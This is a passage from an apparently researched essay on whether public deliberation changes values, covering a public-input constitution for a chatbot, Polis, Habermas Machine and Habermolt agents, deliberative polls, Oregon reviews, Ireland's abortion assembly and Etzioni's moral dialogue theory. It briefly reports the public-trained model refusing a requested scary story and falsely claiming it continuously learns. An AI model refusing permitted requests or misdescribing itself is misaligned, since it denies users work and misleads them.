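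Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps. The models were small by later standards, and the results are mainly useful as a test of whether public input could affect a model at all.

The models performed almost identically on general knowledge (72.3 percent for the public model and 72.4 for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent). Human raters found them about equally helpful. The raters' scores for harm differed slightly, which implies that one model would win about 53 percent of direct comparisons. The paper calls this measure "harmlessness" in its text but "harmfulness" in its results table, so it is unclear which model did better.

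The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a test called BBQ, including age, race, religion and disability. BBQ measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information for an answer. For example, a model might be told about a young man and an old man and asked which of them struggled with a phone. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on disability.

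This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that public input generally makes models less biased. The experiment compared only one public constitution with one company constitution. A developer who added a few principles about objectivity and disability without consulting anyone might have improved the scores just as much. The public model was also more likely to withhold its opinion on political questions, and the same caution may have helped its scores, since a model that declines to guess does well on BBQ.

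That same habit also affected a test that compared the models' answers to opinion poll questions with those of Americans. Although a representative sample of Americans had helped to produce the public model, its answers resembled those of every political group slightly less than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. This is not necessarily a failure, since the participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, not one that shared their politics.

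Individual answers show what can happen when a developer trains a model on a list of popular principles:

- Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real. The other model said it had no view on such controversial claims.
- Asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, apparently because its constitution favoured whichever response was "least scary". The other model told the story.
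- Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model said that it was designed to "continuously learn and improve". The other model correctly explained that it did not learn from new experiences after training.

The last answer fits a principle about learning from mistakes but conflicts with several principles about honesty. Participants had voted on each statement separately, so nobody had considered what to do when two statements conflicted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. They also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

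The experiment didn't test whether participants' values changed. They voted on statements once, and the researchers didn't survey their views before or after the exercise. The constitution records some of the views they already held, as filtered and edited by the researchers.

### Agreement without discussion

Polis is best at finding agreement that goes unnoticed in a public argument. In 2015, Taiwan used it in a debate over whether to allow Uber to operate there. Close to 2,000 people took part, including taxi and Uber drivers, and they split into one group that favoured Uber and one that opposed it. Small and colleagues report that both groups nevertheless supported liability insurance for drivers and fair regulation.

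Agreement depended heavily on wording. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. A fixed questionnaire might have included only the insulting version and recorded a disagreement. Because participants could write new statements, someone found a version both sides accepted.

This could have happened without anyone changing their mind. A taxi driver who supported insurance at the end of the process may have supported it for years. He may have learned that Uber's supporters agreed with him, which would change only his perceived norm. But Small and colleagues present only one set of votes, without measurements from before and after the process.

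Polis also gives participants few chances to persuade each other. Its designers left out a reply function to keep people from dragging the conversation off topic. A participant who dislikes a proposal can vote against it or submit a better one, but can't ask its author to explain it. Two people can agree that an AI system should be fair and never find out that one means equal treatment while the other means extra help for the disadvantaged.

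Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that Polis's developers have redefined consensus as a "computationally surfaced pattern" rather than something people achieve by talking. She describes a civic association in the Netherlands, led by Rogier de la Rive Box, that tried Polis once and stopped using it because members could see no connection between the statements it identified as points of consensus. De la Rive Box believed that consensus required people to talk in person.

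Connor also quotes a defence from Colin Megill, one of Polis's founders. Megill says that most people on social media read without writing, so conversations that depend on written replies reflect the views of a few. He says far more people will click "agree", because it takes little effort.

Voting probably brings in people who would stay silent in a debate, but it requires less of them than deliberation does. This mattered less in Taiwan, where face-to-face discussion followed the online voting. In the 2023 experiment, researchers went from the voting to editing the statements. Huang and colleagues themselves suggest that letting participants deliberate could have produced "a more reflective public voice".

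### A machine that drafts the group's statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine comes closer to a discussion. Participants write down their opinions on a question, and a language model drafts a statement meant to be acceptable to the group. Participants criticise the draft and the model revises it. Unlike Polis, which can only choose among statements that people have submitted, the Habermas Machine can write a compromise that nobody in the group had thought of.

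*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a large British study, published in 2024, in which participants rated an AI model's statements above those of human mediators. This preference is evidence that the model was good at drafting, but it doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed.

Convergence would be better evidence. If two people rate a proposal at 2 and 8 out of 10 before the process and at 4 and 6 afterwards, the gap between them has fallen from 6 points to 2. Their average is still 5, so a deliberative poll that reported only average ratings would not show the change.

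People can converge on a statement without changing their values. Imagine that one participant wants AI agents to ask before every purchase, and another finds constant questions irritating. The machine proposes that agents ask only about purchases over 50 dollars, and both like it. They now agree on a rule, but one still cares most about control and the other about convenience. People might also move towards a group statement because they assume that everyone else has accepted it. A researcher could check for this by asking participants for their views in private.

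### Agents that deliberate for absent people

Participants in the Habermas Machine still have to write, read and criticise drafts. Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues launched, lets AI agents do this work for their users. An agent interviews its user and saves notes on the user's views. It can then join deliberations without asking, write an opinion for the user, propose statements for the whole group and rank the statements that other agents propose. The site combines the rankings using a voting method that compares every pair of statements, and a statement that beats each of the others wins.

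By the time of Low and colleagues' analysis, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. It is doubtful how well those opinions represented anyone, because opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those that followed an interview on the specific topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". The researchers suspect that the language model's own tendencies caused the similarity, though they had only 33 opinions from topic interviews for comparison.

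Users can correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email reminds them to check. But of 91 users who had submitted opinions through agents hosted on the site, only 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may not have looked. The corrections did not show whether an agent had misrepresented its user or the user had changed her mind. Low and colleagues therefore leave open whether this kind of deliberation can change the people it represents.

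They also found a tension between broad support and usefulness. They compared ten ways of producing a group statement and had two language models judge the results. The website's normal method produced the statements that best matched the agents' recorded views, but these scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. When the researchers told a single model to be specific, the scores rose to 3.9 and 2.9, but one judge rated the statements as much less representative of the agents. AI systems made these judgements about ten deliberations, and real users were not asked. Still, the 2023 constitution had a similar weakness, since its cut-off favoured general principles over ones that required a difficult choice.

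Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, measured people's opinions before and after. They first had agents draft policies for simulated people, and found that the agents agreed almost immediately on general statements. To create real disagreement, they changed the task to dividing a fixed budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

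In the main experiment, 746 Americans each took part in three processes. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents representing simulated people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a similar discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone. Participants divided the budget themselves before and after each process.

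Participants changed their own allocations by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they spoke for themselves and 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. The figures are surprisingly close, given that participants with an agent hardly took part. Some of the change may have happened without any deliberation, because people rarely divide a budget in exactly the same way twice, and the experiment had no control group that simply answered the question again. At most, it can show that participants changed their allocations slightly more when they spoke for themselves.

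The study also does not measure the effect of talking to other people, because each participant was the only human in the discussion. Dividing a budget comes closer to expressing values than agreeing with a pleasant principle does, because it requires a trade-off. However, a participant might also move money because she has learned something about which spending works.

Participants rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10, with the agent process at 6.9 and with the single AI at 6.1. Some who used agents felt well represented, but one wrote that their agent was "steamrolled".

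In nearly 6,000 deliberations over a budget, AI agents represented simulated people. Agents pulled the final budget closer to their person's wishes if that person had told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude also had more influence. If a developer used this process to write a constitution, the result might depend partly on who gave the pushiest instructions or had the most persuasive model.

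### Constitutions that the public keeps revising

Anthropic has since written a new constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has sought public input on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Beltoft and colleagues, who focus on national AI models and use Denmark as their example, want the public involved in every revision. They propose that citizens suggest and challenge provisions, and that a committee of citizens and developers decide on them.

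Their most useful idea is to keep disagreements in the document. The committee would give each provision one of three labels:

- *Settled* provisions have the committee's agreement.
- *Contested* provisions include a minority version alongside the main one, with a note of who supports it and why.
- *Underdetermined* provisions leave a question open on purpose, for example because the law differs between countries.

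A disagreement would count as contested only if it survived informed deliberation, concerned values rather than facts, and divided identifiable parts of society rather than scattered individuals. The same committee would write the majority's and the minority's versions, so that the minority's wouldn't be drafted less well.

The 2023 statements about individual liberty and the common good look like candidates for this label. A living constitution could have included both, with a record of who held each view. But the 2023 data could not have shown whether the disagreement met the conditions, because participants had not deliberated and the researchers chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy. Polis's two opinion groups would not have been enough, since the software defines them by how people vote rather than by their place in society.

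A contested label also doesn't settle how the model should behave. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that a model could present both positions, follow the main version by default or refer the question to a person. Each option has its own moral consequences, and an agent that has to decide whether to make a purchase can't act on both positions.

So far Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in a computer simulation, with 1,000 simulated citizens and a committee of 50 that reserved half its seats for developers. Some citizens tried to insert harmful provisions. The committee reliably kept the constitution at least 90 percent free of them until more than 55 percent of citizens were doing this. When developers held at least three-quarters of the seats, the process withstood almost any number of hostile citizens.

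That result follows largely from the assumption that developers always act in good faith, which meant that giving the simulated developers more seats was bound to make the committee safer. A real public might be at least as worried about developers who favour their own company. Giving developers three-quarters of the seats would also leave citizens with little power over a document meant to represent them.

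The simulation also cannot show whether participation changes anyone's values, because each simulated citizen had fixed intentions and each provision was permanently either harmful or harmless. The process is meant to follow a society as its values change, but the simulation included no such change.

A real living constitution could provide better evidence if its organisers planned for it. Before each revision, they would need to put the original statements to a fresh random sample and include a comparison group of people who had not encountered the process. A change of label from "contested" to "settled" wouldn't be enough, because the committee might have new members or the minority might have given up.

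## Whether deliberation lasts and reaches people outside the room

Deliberation can change a society's values only if participants keep their new views and it also influences people who did not take part. The best tests of both conditions are on subjects other than AI, such as immigration, blasphemy and abortion.

### America in One Room, ten months later

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in a Dallas hotel discussing the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. The event, America in One Room, was a deliberative poll. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants from a national survey panel, along with a control group of 844 people. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues followed both groups until after the November 2020 presidential election (*Can Deliberation Have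 Lasting Effects?*, 2024).

Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend. Republicans and Democrats were sharply polarised on 26 of them. By Sunday, the two parties' averages had moved significantly closer on 20 of those, while the control group's views had hardly changed. Opinion shifted by as much as 40 percentage points among Republicans on the most hardline immigration proposals, and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution.

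To see whether this lasted, Fishkin and colleagues averaged each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). When they asked the same questions again in July 2020, participants had moved much of the way back toward their original scores. A small difference remained, but it largely disappeared when participants were compared with the control group.

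Participants' feelings about each other followed the same course. According to NORC's *America in One Room*, Democrats' positive feelings towards Republicans rose by 13 points over the weekend, and Republicans' towards Democrats by 14. The organisers report on PolicyEd, a public policy website, that these feelings had mostly reverted a year later.

Fishkin and colleagues point out that participants went home to one of the most polarising campaigns in recent memory. They argue that the reversal doesn't undermine the poll as an estimate of informed opinion, but accept that it is a problem for anyone who hopes deliberation will change the wider society.

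Opinions people form by deliberating about AI might last longer than those about immigration. Republicans who softened on immigration at the Dallas event went back to a party that was campaigning on the issue, whereas few politicians in 2023 had a position on whether chatbots should remember past conversations. But people may soon forget a view that nobody around them discusses. Meta's 2023 chatbot forum can't show whether opinions lasted, because its results compare only the answers from before and after the event.

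### What did last

In 2020, participants in America in One Room were still more interested in politics than the control group was. They followed the election more closely, were more likely to think their political opinions were "worth listening to", and were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. Their scores on that last question had not risen by the end of the weekend, so they must have learned this later, on their own.

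Their voting intentions differed too. In October 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. That is a surprisingly large difference after one weekend, and there are reasons to doubt that the weekend caused all of it.

Fishkin and colleagues checked whether different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups, and found that the demographic and party differences between the groups stayed stable over time. Uneven dropout is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but a political difference that existed from the start still could.

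They therefore built a statistical model that predicted the control group's votes from 2019 data, including party, policy views and opinions of both candidates, and applied it to the participants. The predictions were about right for most participants, but those who had started slightly left of centre, with scores between 3 and 5, chose Biden more often than predicted. The weekend may well have influenced this group, though the raw gap between participants and controls probably overstates the effect.

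One possible explanation for how a weekend could affect a vote a year later is that participants shifted to the left during the event. Fishkin and colleagues estimated how far taking part moved people to the left and how strongly such a move predicted a vote for Biden, then multiplied the two estimates to get the indirect effect. It was about 2 percentage points for the whole sample and 6 points for the group that started between 3 and 5. A 24-point difference in the margin between two candidates implies a difference of roughly 12 points in Biden's support, so the shift to the left explains only a small part of it.

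Even those 2 points may not be an effect of deliberation. Two people can have the same score in one survey although one of them leans further left, and a second survey may reveal the difference. The one further left would then appear to have moved left, and would also be more likely to vote for Biden, even if the weekend had not influenced her.

Participants' votes matched their policy positions more closely than the control group's did, which is the more convincing result. This fits the earlier evidence from deliberative polls that people work out which policies suit the values they already hold.

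If deliberation makes people more engaged, one response is to involve far more people. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed a national holiday called Deliberation Day, on which the whole country would discuss the issues in small groups. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which also moderated the chatbot forum, has handled up to 1,000 people in 104 groups at once. But a larger event would not stop opinions from fading. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that a mass deliberation would have to be held shortly before an election to have much effect on the result.

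### How a mini-public might influence everyone else

The alternative is to keep the mini-public small and rely on spillover, its effect on people who did not take part. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, van der Does and Jacquet reviewed 60 studies, published between 1999 and 2018, of spillover and of long-term effects on participants, and called the evidence for most of these effects "tentative". Their companion review, *The Consequences of Deliberative Minipublics*, covers 35 years of research on mini-publics and finds that most of it took a narrow view of their possible effects.

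A panel's conclusions could reach the public in several ways. Journalists may report them, or participants may tell their friends. A government can post a summary to every voter, or hold a referendum that asks every voter to take a side. People may also trust a panel because its members are ordinary citizens like themselves who aren't defending a seat in parliament.

People who adopt a panel's view only because they trust the panel may not keep it. Suppose a woman hears on the radio that a citizens' panel wants AI agents to ask before they pay for anything. She decides that the panel must know best and starts supporting the rule. But she couldn't say why agents should ask, and she may drop the view when another panel reaches a different one.

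The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to this kind of deference. *Scaling up Deliberation* (Suiter, Muradova and colleagues, 2020) summarises her argument that a mini-public that shapes policy directly makes that policy less legitimate, because it bypasses deliberation among the wider public. She thinks a mini-public should instead prompt other people to think for themselves. Others, including Ingham and Levin, who tested public reactions in a survey experiment on Social Security reform (*Effects of Deliberative Minipublics on Public Opinion*), think a panel's conclusion can be a useful proxy for people who know little about a policy.

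### A page in the voters' pamphlet

The US state of Oregon has the most direct way of getting a mini-public's conclusions to the electorate. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, which the legislature set up in 2009, a randomly selected panel spends four or five days studying an upcoming ballot measure. The panel then writes a one-page statement, which the state prints in the official pamphlet it posts to every registered voter. The statement describes the process, lists the findings that most panellists considered accurate and important, gives arguments for and against the measure, and reports how many panellists ended up on each side.

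This last figure seems to matter less than one might expect. Suiter and colleagues cite a review by Gastil and Knobloch of survey experiments on all the American panels since 2010. Gastil and Knobloch found that seeing the panel's vote did not by itself predict any change in voters' judgements, and concluded that the statement's content is what counts. This partly answers Lafont, since voters apparently do not just copy the panel. But it also means a company could not expect to win people over by announcing that a mini-public had approved its rules.

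Researchers have looked mainly at what voters learn. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) examines thirteen experiments with these reviews and describes the statements as a way to get around motivated reasoning, people's tendency to accept the facts that suit their side. *Are Voters Influenced by the Results of a Consensus Conference?* suggests that telling voters what a deliberating group concluded could also be an economical way to influence their policy attitudes with evidence.

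Many experiments, including one by Boulianne in 2018, tell respondents both what a mini-public recommended and why, so it is hard to tell which of the two had the effect. Suiter and colleagues tried to separate them before Ireland's 2018 referendum on blasphemy. They surveyed 776 Irish citizens and used material from the Constitutional Convention, a mini-public that had already considered the issue. They compared three amounts of information:

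- a short description of the Convention and its position;
- the same description with the Convention's main reasons;
- all of this, plus arguments for and against the change.

Reading about the Convention and its findings increased people's knowledge of the issue, though not in every case. Including arguments from both sides increased readers' empathy for the other side but reduced the gain in knowledge. This may be because people who have just read two opposing lists are less sure which statements are facts. An organiser who wants a page to both inform readers and increase empathy may therefore have to compromise.

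Blasphemy was a deliberately hard case, because people's moral attitudes tend to be more fixed than their other opinions. But the results concern knowledge and empathy, which can increase without moral attitudes changing. A voter can understand why a neighbour wants to keep a blasphemy law, and feel more kindly towards him, while caring about free speech as much as before.

### What the Irish assemblies changed

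Ireland is the best-known case of a mini-public preceding a national decision on a moral question. Voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015, after the Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 had deliberated on it. The Citizens' Assembly, which followed in 2016, considered abortion. According to a Gazette report on the referendum, its 99 members voted 64 to 36 percent for no restrictions on abortion in early pregnancy. In May 2018, 66.4 percent of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban on abortion.

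Opinion on abortion had been moving for decades, so the similarity of the two results doesn't show that the Assembly persuaded the country. *The Death of Conservative Ireland?* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) describes how 66.9 percent of voters put the ban into the constitution in 1983. In 1992, 65 percent rejected an attempt to tighten it, and large majorities accepted the right to travel abroad for an abortion and to receive information about it. Weekly attendance at mass fell from 90 percent in 1973 to 48 percent in 2001, and to 30 percent among the voters interviewed in 2018.

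Research published in 2011, before either mini-public met, found a dramatic shift towards liberal views on moral issues among both churchgoers and others. In the 2018 referendum, 87 percent of voters under 25 chose Yes, compared with 30 percent of those over 75. Much of this gap probably arose because younger voters grew up in a different Ireland. People may also become more conservative as they age, but a few weekends of deliberation could hardly have produced such a gap.

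There is some evidence on the other side. Involve's *Citizens' Assembly behind Irish abortion referendum* (2018) reports that critics thought the Assembly too liberal to represent the public, and that a poll in May 2017 seemed to support them. A year later the public voted much as the Assembly had, so if it was less liberal than the Assembly in 2017, it may have moved towards the Assembly's view. However, the referendum didn't ask the question on which the critics and the Assembly disagreed. Palese's *The Irish abortion referendum* (2018) explains that voters were choosing whether to let parliament regulate abortion by law. Someone who wanted abortion allowed only in a few tragic cases could vote Yes without agreeing with the Assembly about early pregnancy.

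Opinion moved little in the final months. Polls in 2018 averaged 70 percent Yes among people who stated a clear intention, slightly above the final result. The Gazette reports that many voters had made up their minds before the official eight-week campaign, and that women's stories of travelling to England or taking pills bought online affected people more than the public debate did. The Assembly could still have influenced voters, since it had voted more than a year before the referendum. But those stories also reached people through the kind of conversation Etzioni describes, which can happen without an assembly.

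### Who knew about the Assembly

Elkink and colleagues provide the main evidence that the Assembly affected votes. Their exit poll asked three factual questions about it, such as whether experts had informed its discussions. Each correct answer went with higher odds of voting Yes, even among people with similar backgrounds, religious habits and views on abortion. The coefficient was 0.347, which means that the odds rose by a factor of

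$$e^{0.347} \approx 1.41.$$

For a voter otherwise equally likely to vote Yes or No, one more correct answer would raise the probability of a Yes from 50 to about 59 percent. The effect was smaller when the researchers counted missing answers as wrong, with each correct answer multiplying the odds of a Yes by about 1.2. Trust in the Assembly made no measurable difference.

People who favoured change may have followed the Assembly more closely. Adjusting for their views on abortion helps with this problem, but one of the three test questions creates another. It asked whether only citizens who favoured repeal had taken part. The correct answer was no, but an opponent who suspected the Assembly was rigged would be more likely to say yes. The test may have measured some people's hostility to the Assembly as well as their ignorance of it.

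Elkink and colleagues compared people who held the same position on abortion and found that those who knew more about the Assembly were more willing to vote for a change in the law. If that knowledge had a causal effect, it was on how people voted rather than on their values. Similarly, Suiter and Reidy (2020), in *Does deliberation help deliver informed electorates*, found that Irish voters' choices matched their core values more closely in referendums that followed a deliberative phase. That is a real benefit, but it concerns values the voters already held.

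In the exit poll, about a third of the 3,779 people interviewed, or roughly 1,260, were asked three questions about the Assembly. The analysis included only 771 of them, leaving out anyone who did not answer all three. Some of the others may have been in a hurry, but the number left out suggests that a good many voters were unsure of basic facts about the Assembly. People who have barely heard of a mini-public are unlikely to have taken their values from it.

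### Getting the question asked

The case that the Assembly affected the political agenda is stronger. Irish politicians had avoided the issue of abortion for years because earlier referendums had been bitter. When the governing party, Fine Gael, passed a very limited abortion law in 2013, some of its members of parliament resigned and founded a rival party. The Assembly allowed the government to act on a recommendation from ordinary citizens instead of starting the argument itself. An all-party committee of parliament considered the Assembly's report and also took a liberal position, and the referendum followed within months. Palese credits the Assembly with helping to break years of deadlock.

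Even so, the question was returning to the political agenda before the Assembly met. During the 2016 talks to form a government, at least one independent member of parliament, Katherine Zappone, made a referendum a condition of joining. The Assembly may have made the proposal bolder, or made it safer for cautious politicians to support. Without it, Ireland might still have held a referendum, perhaps later and on narrower terms.

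A comparison with Canada also suggests that a mini-public's backing is not enough to carry a referendum. Ireland modelled its citizens' assemblies on those in British Columbia and Ontario, whose proposals went to referendums too but did not pass.

Deliberation about AI is also less likely to reach the wider public because nobody holds a referendum on a company's rules for its chatbot. Irish voters had to decide on abortion themselves, and months of debate reached even people who had never heard of the Assembly. A developer can adopt a mini-public's recommendations without its customers noticing, in which case there is no spillover to measure.

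### Accepting a decision without agreeing with it

A mini-public might still be useful to people it fails to persuade. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate when they did not get their way. A user who finds confirmation screens irritating might put up with them, without changing her values, if she thought the people who asked for them had a fair say and good reasons.

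*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with 181 Americans recruited online. Participants voted on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. They then saw a simulated decision that went against them, whichever way they had voted.

Before seeing the decision, about half of the participants explored a map of other people's views. An AI system had interviewed these people, predicted their support for each proposal and picked out relevant experiences. Participants could click on a person to hear parts of the interview. On average, they visited about four people and listened for six minutes. The other half saw only the decision. An AI had also interviewed some members of both groups.

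The table shows the map's estimated effect, in standard deviations, for people who had not given an interview. The ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the decision | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the outcome | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Support for the policy | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

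The first two effects are large, but the third is weaker and falls just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level. Support for the policies did not measurably change. One participant said that hearing about other people's backgrounds made their views understandable, "but I still disagree".

People who used the map were somewhat more likely to say their position had shifted, but their policy ratings hardly differed from everyone else's. This is a good reason to distrust participants' own reports as evidence that a forum changed their minds.

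The map's effect on trust was only about 0.18 among people who had given an interview, 0.53 smaller than among those who had not. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested and so resented losing more. If that is right, the people who put the most into a consultation on AI may find its result hardest to accept.

The experiment is limited as evidence about mini-publics because no group deliberated and the decisions had no consequences. The researchers also selected the people on the map so that most seemed to oppose the participant's view. The comparison group received very little explanation, so a plain list of reasons might have worked almost as well as the recorded voices.

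The public may also trust real mini-publics less at the outset. In *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, Már and Gastil surveyed voters in three American states and found that, on average, they were uncertain about the panels or leaned towards distrust. Trust was higher among people of colour, poorer people and the young. A panel's statement might therefore reassure some of the people who usually have least influence but leave many others suspicious.

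The Irish exit poll couldn't measure losers' consent, because it asked voters about their trust in the Assembly before anyone knew the result. Ireland would otherwise have been a good place to study it, since about a third of those who voted in 2018 were on the losing side.

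## How moral dialogue is supposed to change a society's values

Irish opinion on abortion had been changing for decades before the Citizens' Assembly met. Amitai Etzioni's theory of moral dialogue is an attempt to explain slow changes of this kind. In *Happiness is the Wrong Metric* (2018), he describes the process in stages and uses same-sex marriage in the United States as his main example.

### From baseline to closure

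Etzioni starts with a baseline, the moral view that most people held before the dialogue. In the 1950s, for example, Americans dumped rubbish in lakes and streams without feeling any duty to the environment. A few clergy and academics may have objected, but they did not start a wider argument.

A starter then gets people talking. It is often a "moral brief", a text that criticises the existing morality and proposes a replacement. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* did this for the environment in 1962. An event can also be a starter, such as the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, but a brief followed in every case Etzioni examined. He thinks movements that only criticise tend to disrupt a society without transforming it.

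The next stage is local conversation, in which people rethink a moral position by arguing about it over dinner, in bars, and at meetings of clubs and congregations. Etzioni doubts that a speech can replace these conversations, and notes that President Carter's attempt to make saving energy a moral test mostly backfired. National organisations and the media then link the local conversations into a society-wide one, which Etzioni calls a megalogue.

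Dramatisation keeps public attention on the issue. Sit-ins, demonstrations and court cases give television something to show, and they stir emotions that an argument may not.

At closure, enough people share the new moral view that they voluntarily change their behaviour, and the law changes too. For example, Americans began to recycle, and the government founded the Environmental Protection Agency. By 2016, 74 percent of American adults said the country should do whatever it takes to protect the environment.

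Etzioni cares most that people follow norms voluntarily. In a 1961 study of organisations, he distinguished three ways of getting people to behave well: forcing them, paying them and convincing them that it is right. People cheat when they are forced and do as little as they can when they are paid, but those who are convinced need no supervision. He argues that smoking bans met little resistance because most Americans already thought it wrong to smoke near others, whereas Prohibition failed for lack of such agreement. Laws still matter, because people who follow a norm feel like "suckers" if others break it and go unpunished.

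The stages don't always come in this order. Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat before Martin Luther King's speeches gave the civil rights movement its brief. Etzioni hypothesizes that a dialogue needs all the stages to succeed, but that they can come in any order.

### Between reasoning and emotion

Etzioni puts moral dialogue in a third category, the "non-rational", a term he takes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons. He objects to the habit of sorting all discussion into either dispassionate reasoning or heated emotion.

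For example, a man who supports the death penalty because he thinks it deters murderers might change his mind after seeing the crime figures. A woman who believes the state should never deliberately kill anyone probably won't care about the figures. But her view, unlike a dislike of olives, commits her to giving reasons, and others can ask whether those reasons fit her views on war.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt is less confident in such reasons. As Etzioni reads him, people are driven by emotion and invent their reasons afterwards. Etzioni replies that moral arguments would then make no difference, but this is a weak reply because they may make very little. His example of a father who catches his son smoking is stronger. The father's reasons may well be rationalisations, but they still matter if hearing them makes the boy more likely to stop than shouting alone would. Etzioni offers this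 as a thought experiment, though researchers could test it.

He also describes two ways moral dialogues resolve conflicts. One is to appeal to an overarching value that both sides hold. The philosopher Robert Goodin did this for smoking by pointing out that smokers and non-smokers both accept that one person's liberty ends where another's space begins. Smoke enters the non-smoker's space, while the non-smoker doesn't intrude on the smoker's, so the non-smoker should prevail.

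The other is to bring in a third value. Some American groups on opposite sides of the abortion debate agreed to work together to improve the care of children, which both sides wanted. This can make opponents friendlier, but it leaves the original disagreement unresolved.

Appealing to an overarching value works only if people agree on which value applies. In his introduction to Etzioni's theory in *Amitai Etzioni*, Schumaker (2018) points out that supporters of same-sex marriage could appeal to freedom and equality, and traditionalists to the sanctity of conventional families and the importance of raising children. Americans widely accept all of these values, so agreement on them could not settle the matter.

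### The case of same-sex marriage

In 1996, 68 percent of Americans said that the law should not recognise same-sex marriages (Gallup, 2026). That year, Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act by large majorities, defining marriage for federal purposes as the union of one man and one woman.

In Etzioni's account, the dialogue about same-sex marriage started when Vermont recognised civil unions in 2000, and took off in 2004, when Massachusetts became the first state to legalise same-sex marriage. *The New York Times* ran about 230 articles containing the phrase "gay marriage" from 2000 to 2003, and more than 1,500 from 2004 to 2007. Hawaii's Supreme Court had suggested in 1993 that refusing to marry same-sex couples might be unconstitutional, but Etzioni does not count this as the real starter because it mainly produced a backlash. By 2001, 35 states had passed laws against same-sex marriage.

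Court cases and protests dramatised the issue of same-sex marriage, especially after Californians voted to ban it in 2008. Closure came in June 2015, when the Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage in every state. A month earlier, 60 percent of Americans had told Gallup they supported it.

Most of Etzioni's evidence for the dialogue itself measures how much people talked. In 2013, for instance, a campaign group asked supporters of same-sex marriage to change their Facebook pictures to a red equals sign, and updates to profile pictures rose by 120 percent. The people who did this presumably supported same-sex marriage already. They may have changed their friends' sense of what other people accept, but the figure doesn't show that they persuaded anyone.

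Maine provides a more direct measure. Before a 2012 referendum there, campaigners tried a new kind of canvassing in which they asked open-ended questions and invited people to talk about their own experiences. They held over 200,000 of these conversations. Etzioni repeats an estimate, from a 2016 book by David Cole, that the conversations changed the position of 12,500 voters, or about 6 percent.

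He doesn't explain how anyone arrived at this number, and he mentions no comparison group, such as researchers use in randomised canvassing experiments.

Even a 6 percent success rate could change a country, though, if people had enough conversations. Suppose that each one permanently persuades 6.25 percent of the opponents who take part. Opposition fell from 68 percent in 1996 to 37 percent in May 2015, and the number of conversations $n$ that each opponent would need is given by

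$$68 \times (1 - 0.0625)^n = 37, \qquad n \approx 9.4.$$

Nine or ten serious conversations in 19 years does not seem impossible. But this assumes that nobody talks a supporter out of their view, and that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. The people who still disagree by then are likely to be the hardest to persuade.

### Did opinion speed up after 2004?

If the Massachusetts decision started a national dialogue, opinion should have moved faster afterwards. Results from the two main surveys differ on whether it did. The table shows the percentage in favour of same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls and in the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey. The General Social Survey figures are taken from Burge (2019).

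| Year | Gallup | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | – | 12.4 |
| 1996 | 27 | – |
| 2004 | 42 | 29.6 |
| 2010 | 44 | 46.4 |
| 2014 | 55 | 56.5 |
| 2018 | 67 | about 67 |
| 2023 | 71 | – |
| 2026 | 65 | – |

In the General Social Survey, support rose by 17 points in the 16 years before 2004 and by another 17 in the six years after. That fits Etzioni's account well, though the survey didn't ask the question between 1988 and 2004, so the faster rise may have begun before 2004. In Gallup's polls, support rose by 15 points in the eight years before 2004 and by only 2 in the next six.

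Part of the disagreement probably comes from the order of the questions. Gallup found 42 percent support for same-sex marriage in a poll that first asked about gay rights and relations, but only 32 to 36 percent in four other 2004 polls that didn't include those questions. Such a large difference suggests that many people had not yet settled on a view. It also means that neither survey dates the change precisely enough to confirm a take-off in 2004.

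### Rival explanations

Support for gay marriage could also rise without anyone changing their mind, because older opponents died and more tolerant young people reached adulthood. Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013) attributes much of the rise to the arrival of the Millennial generation.

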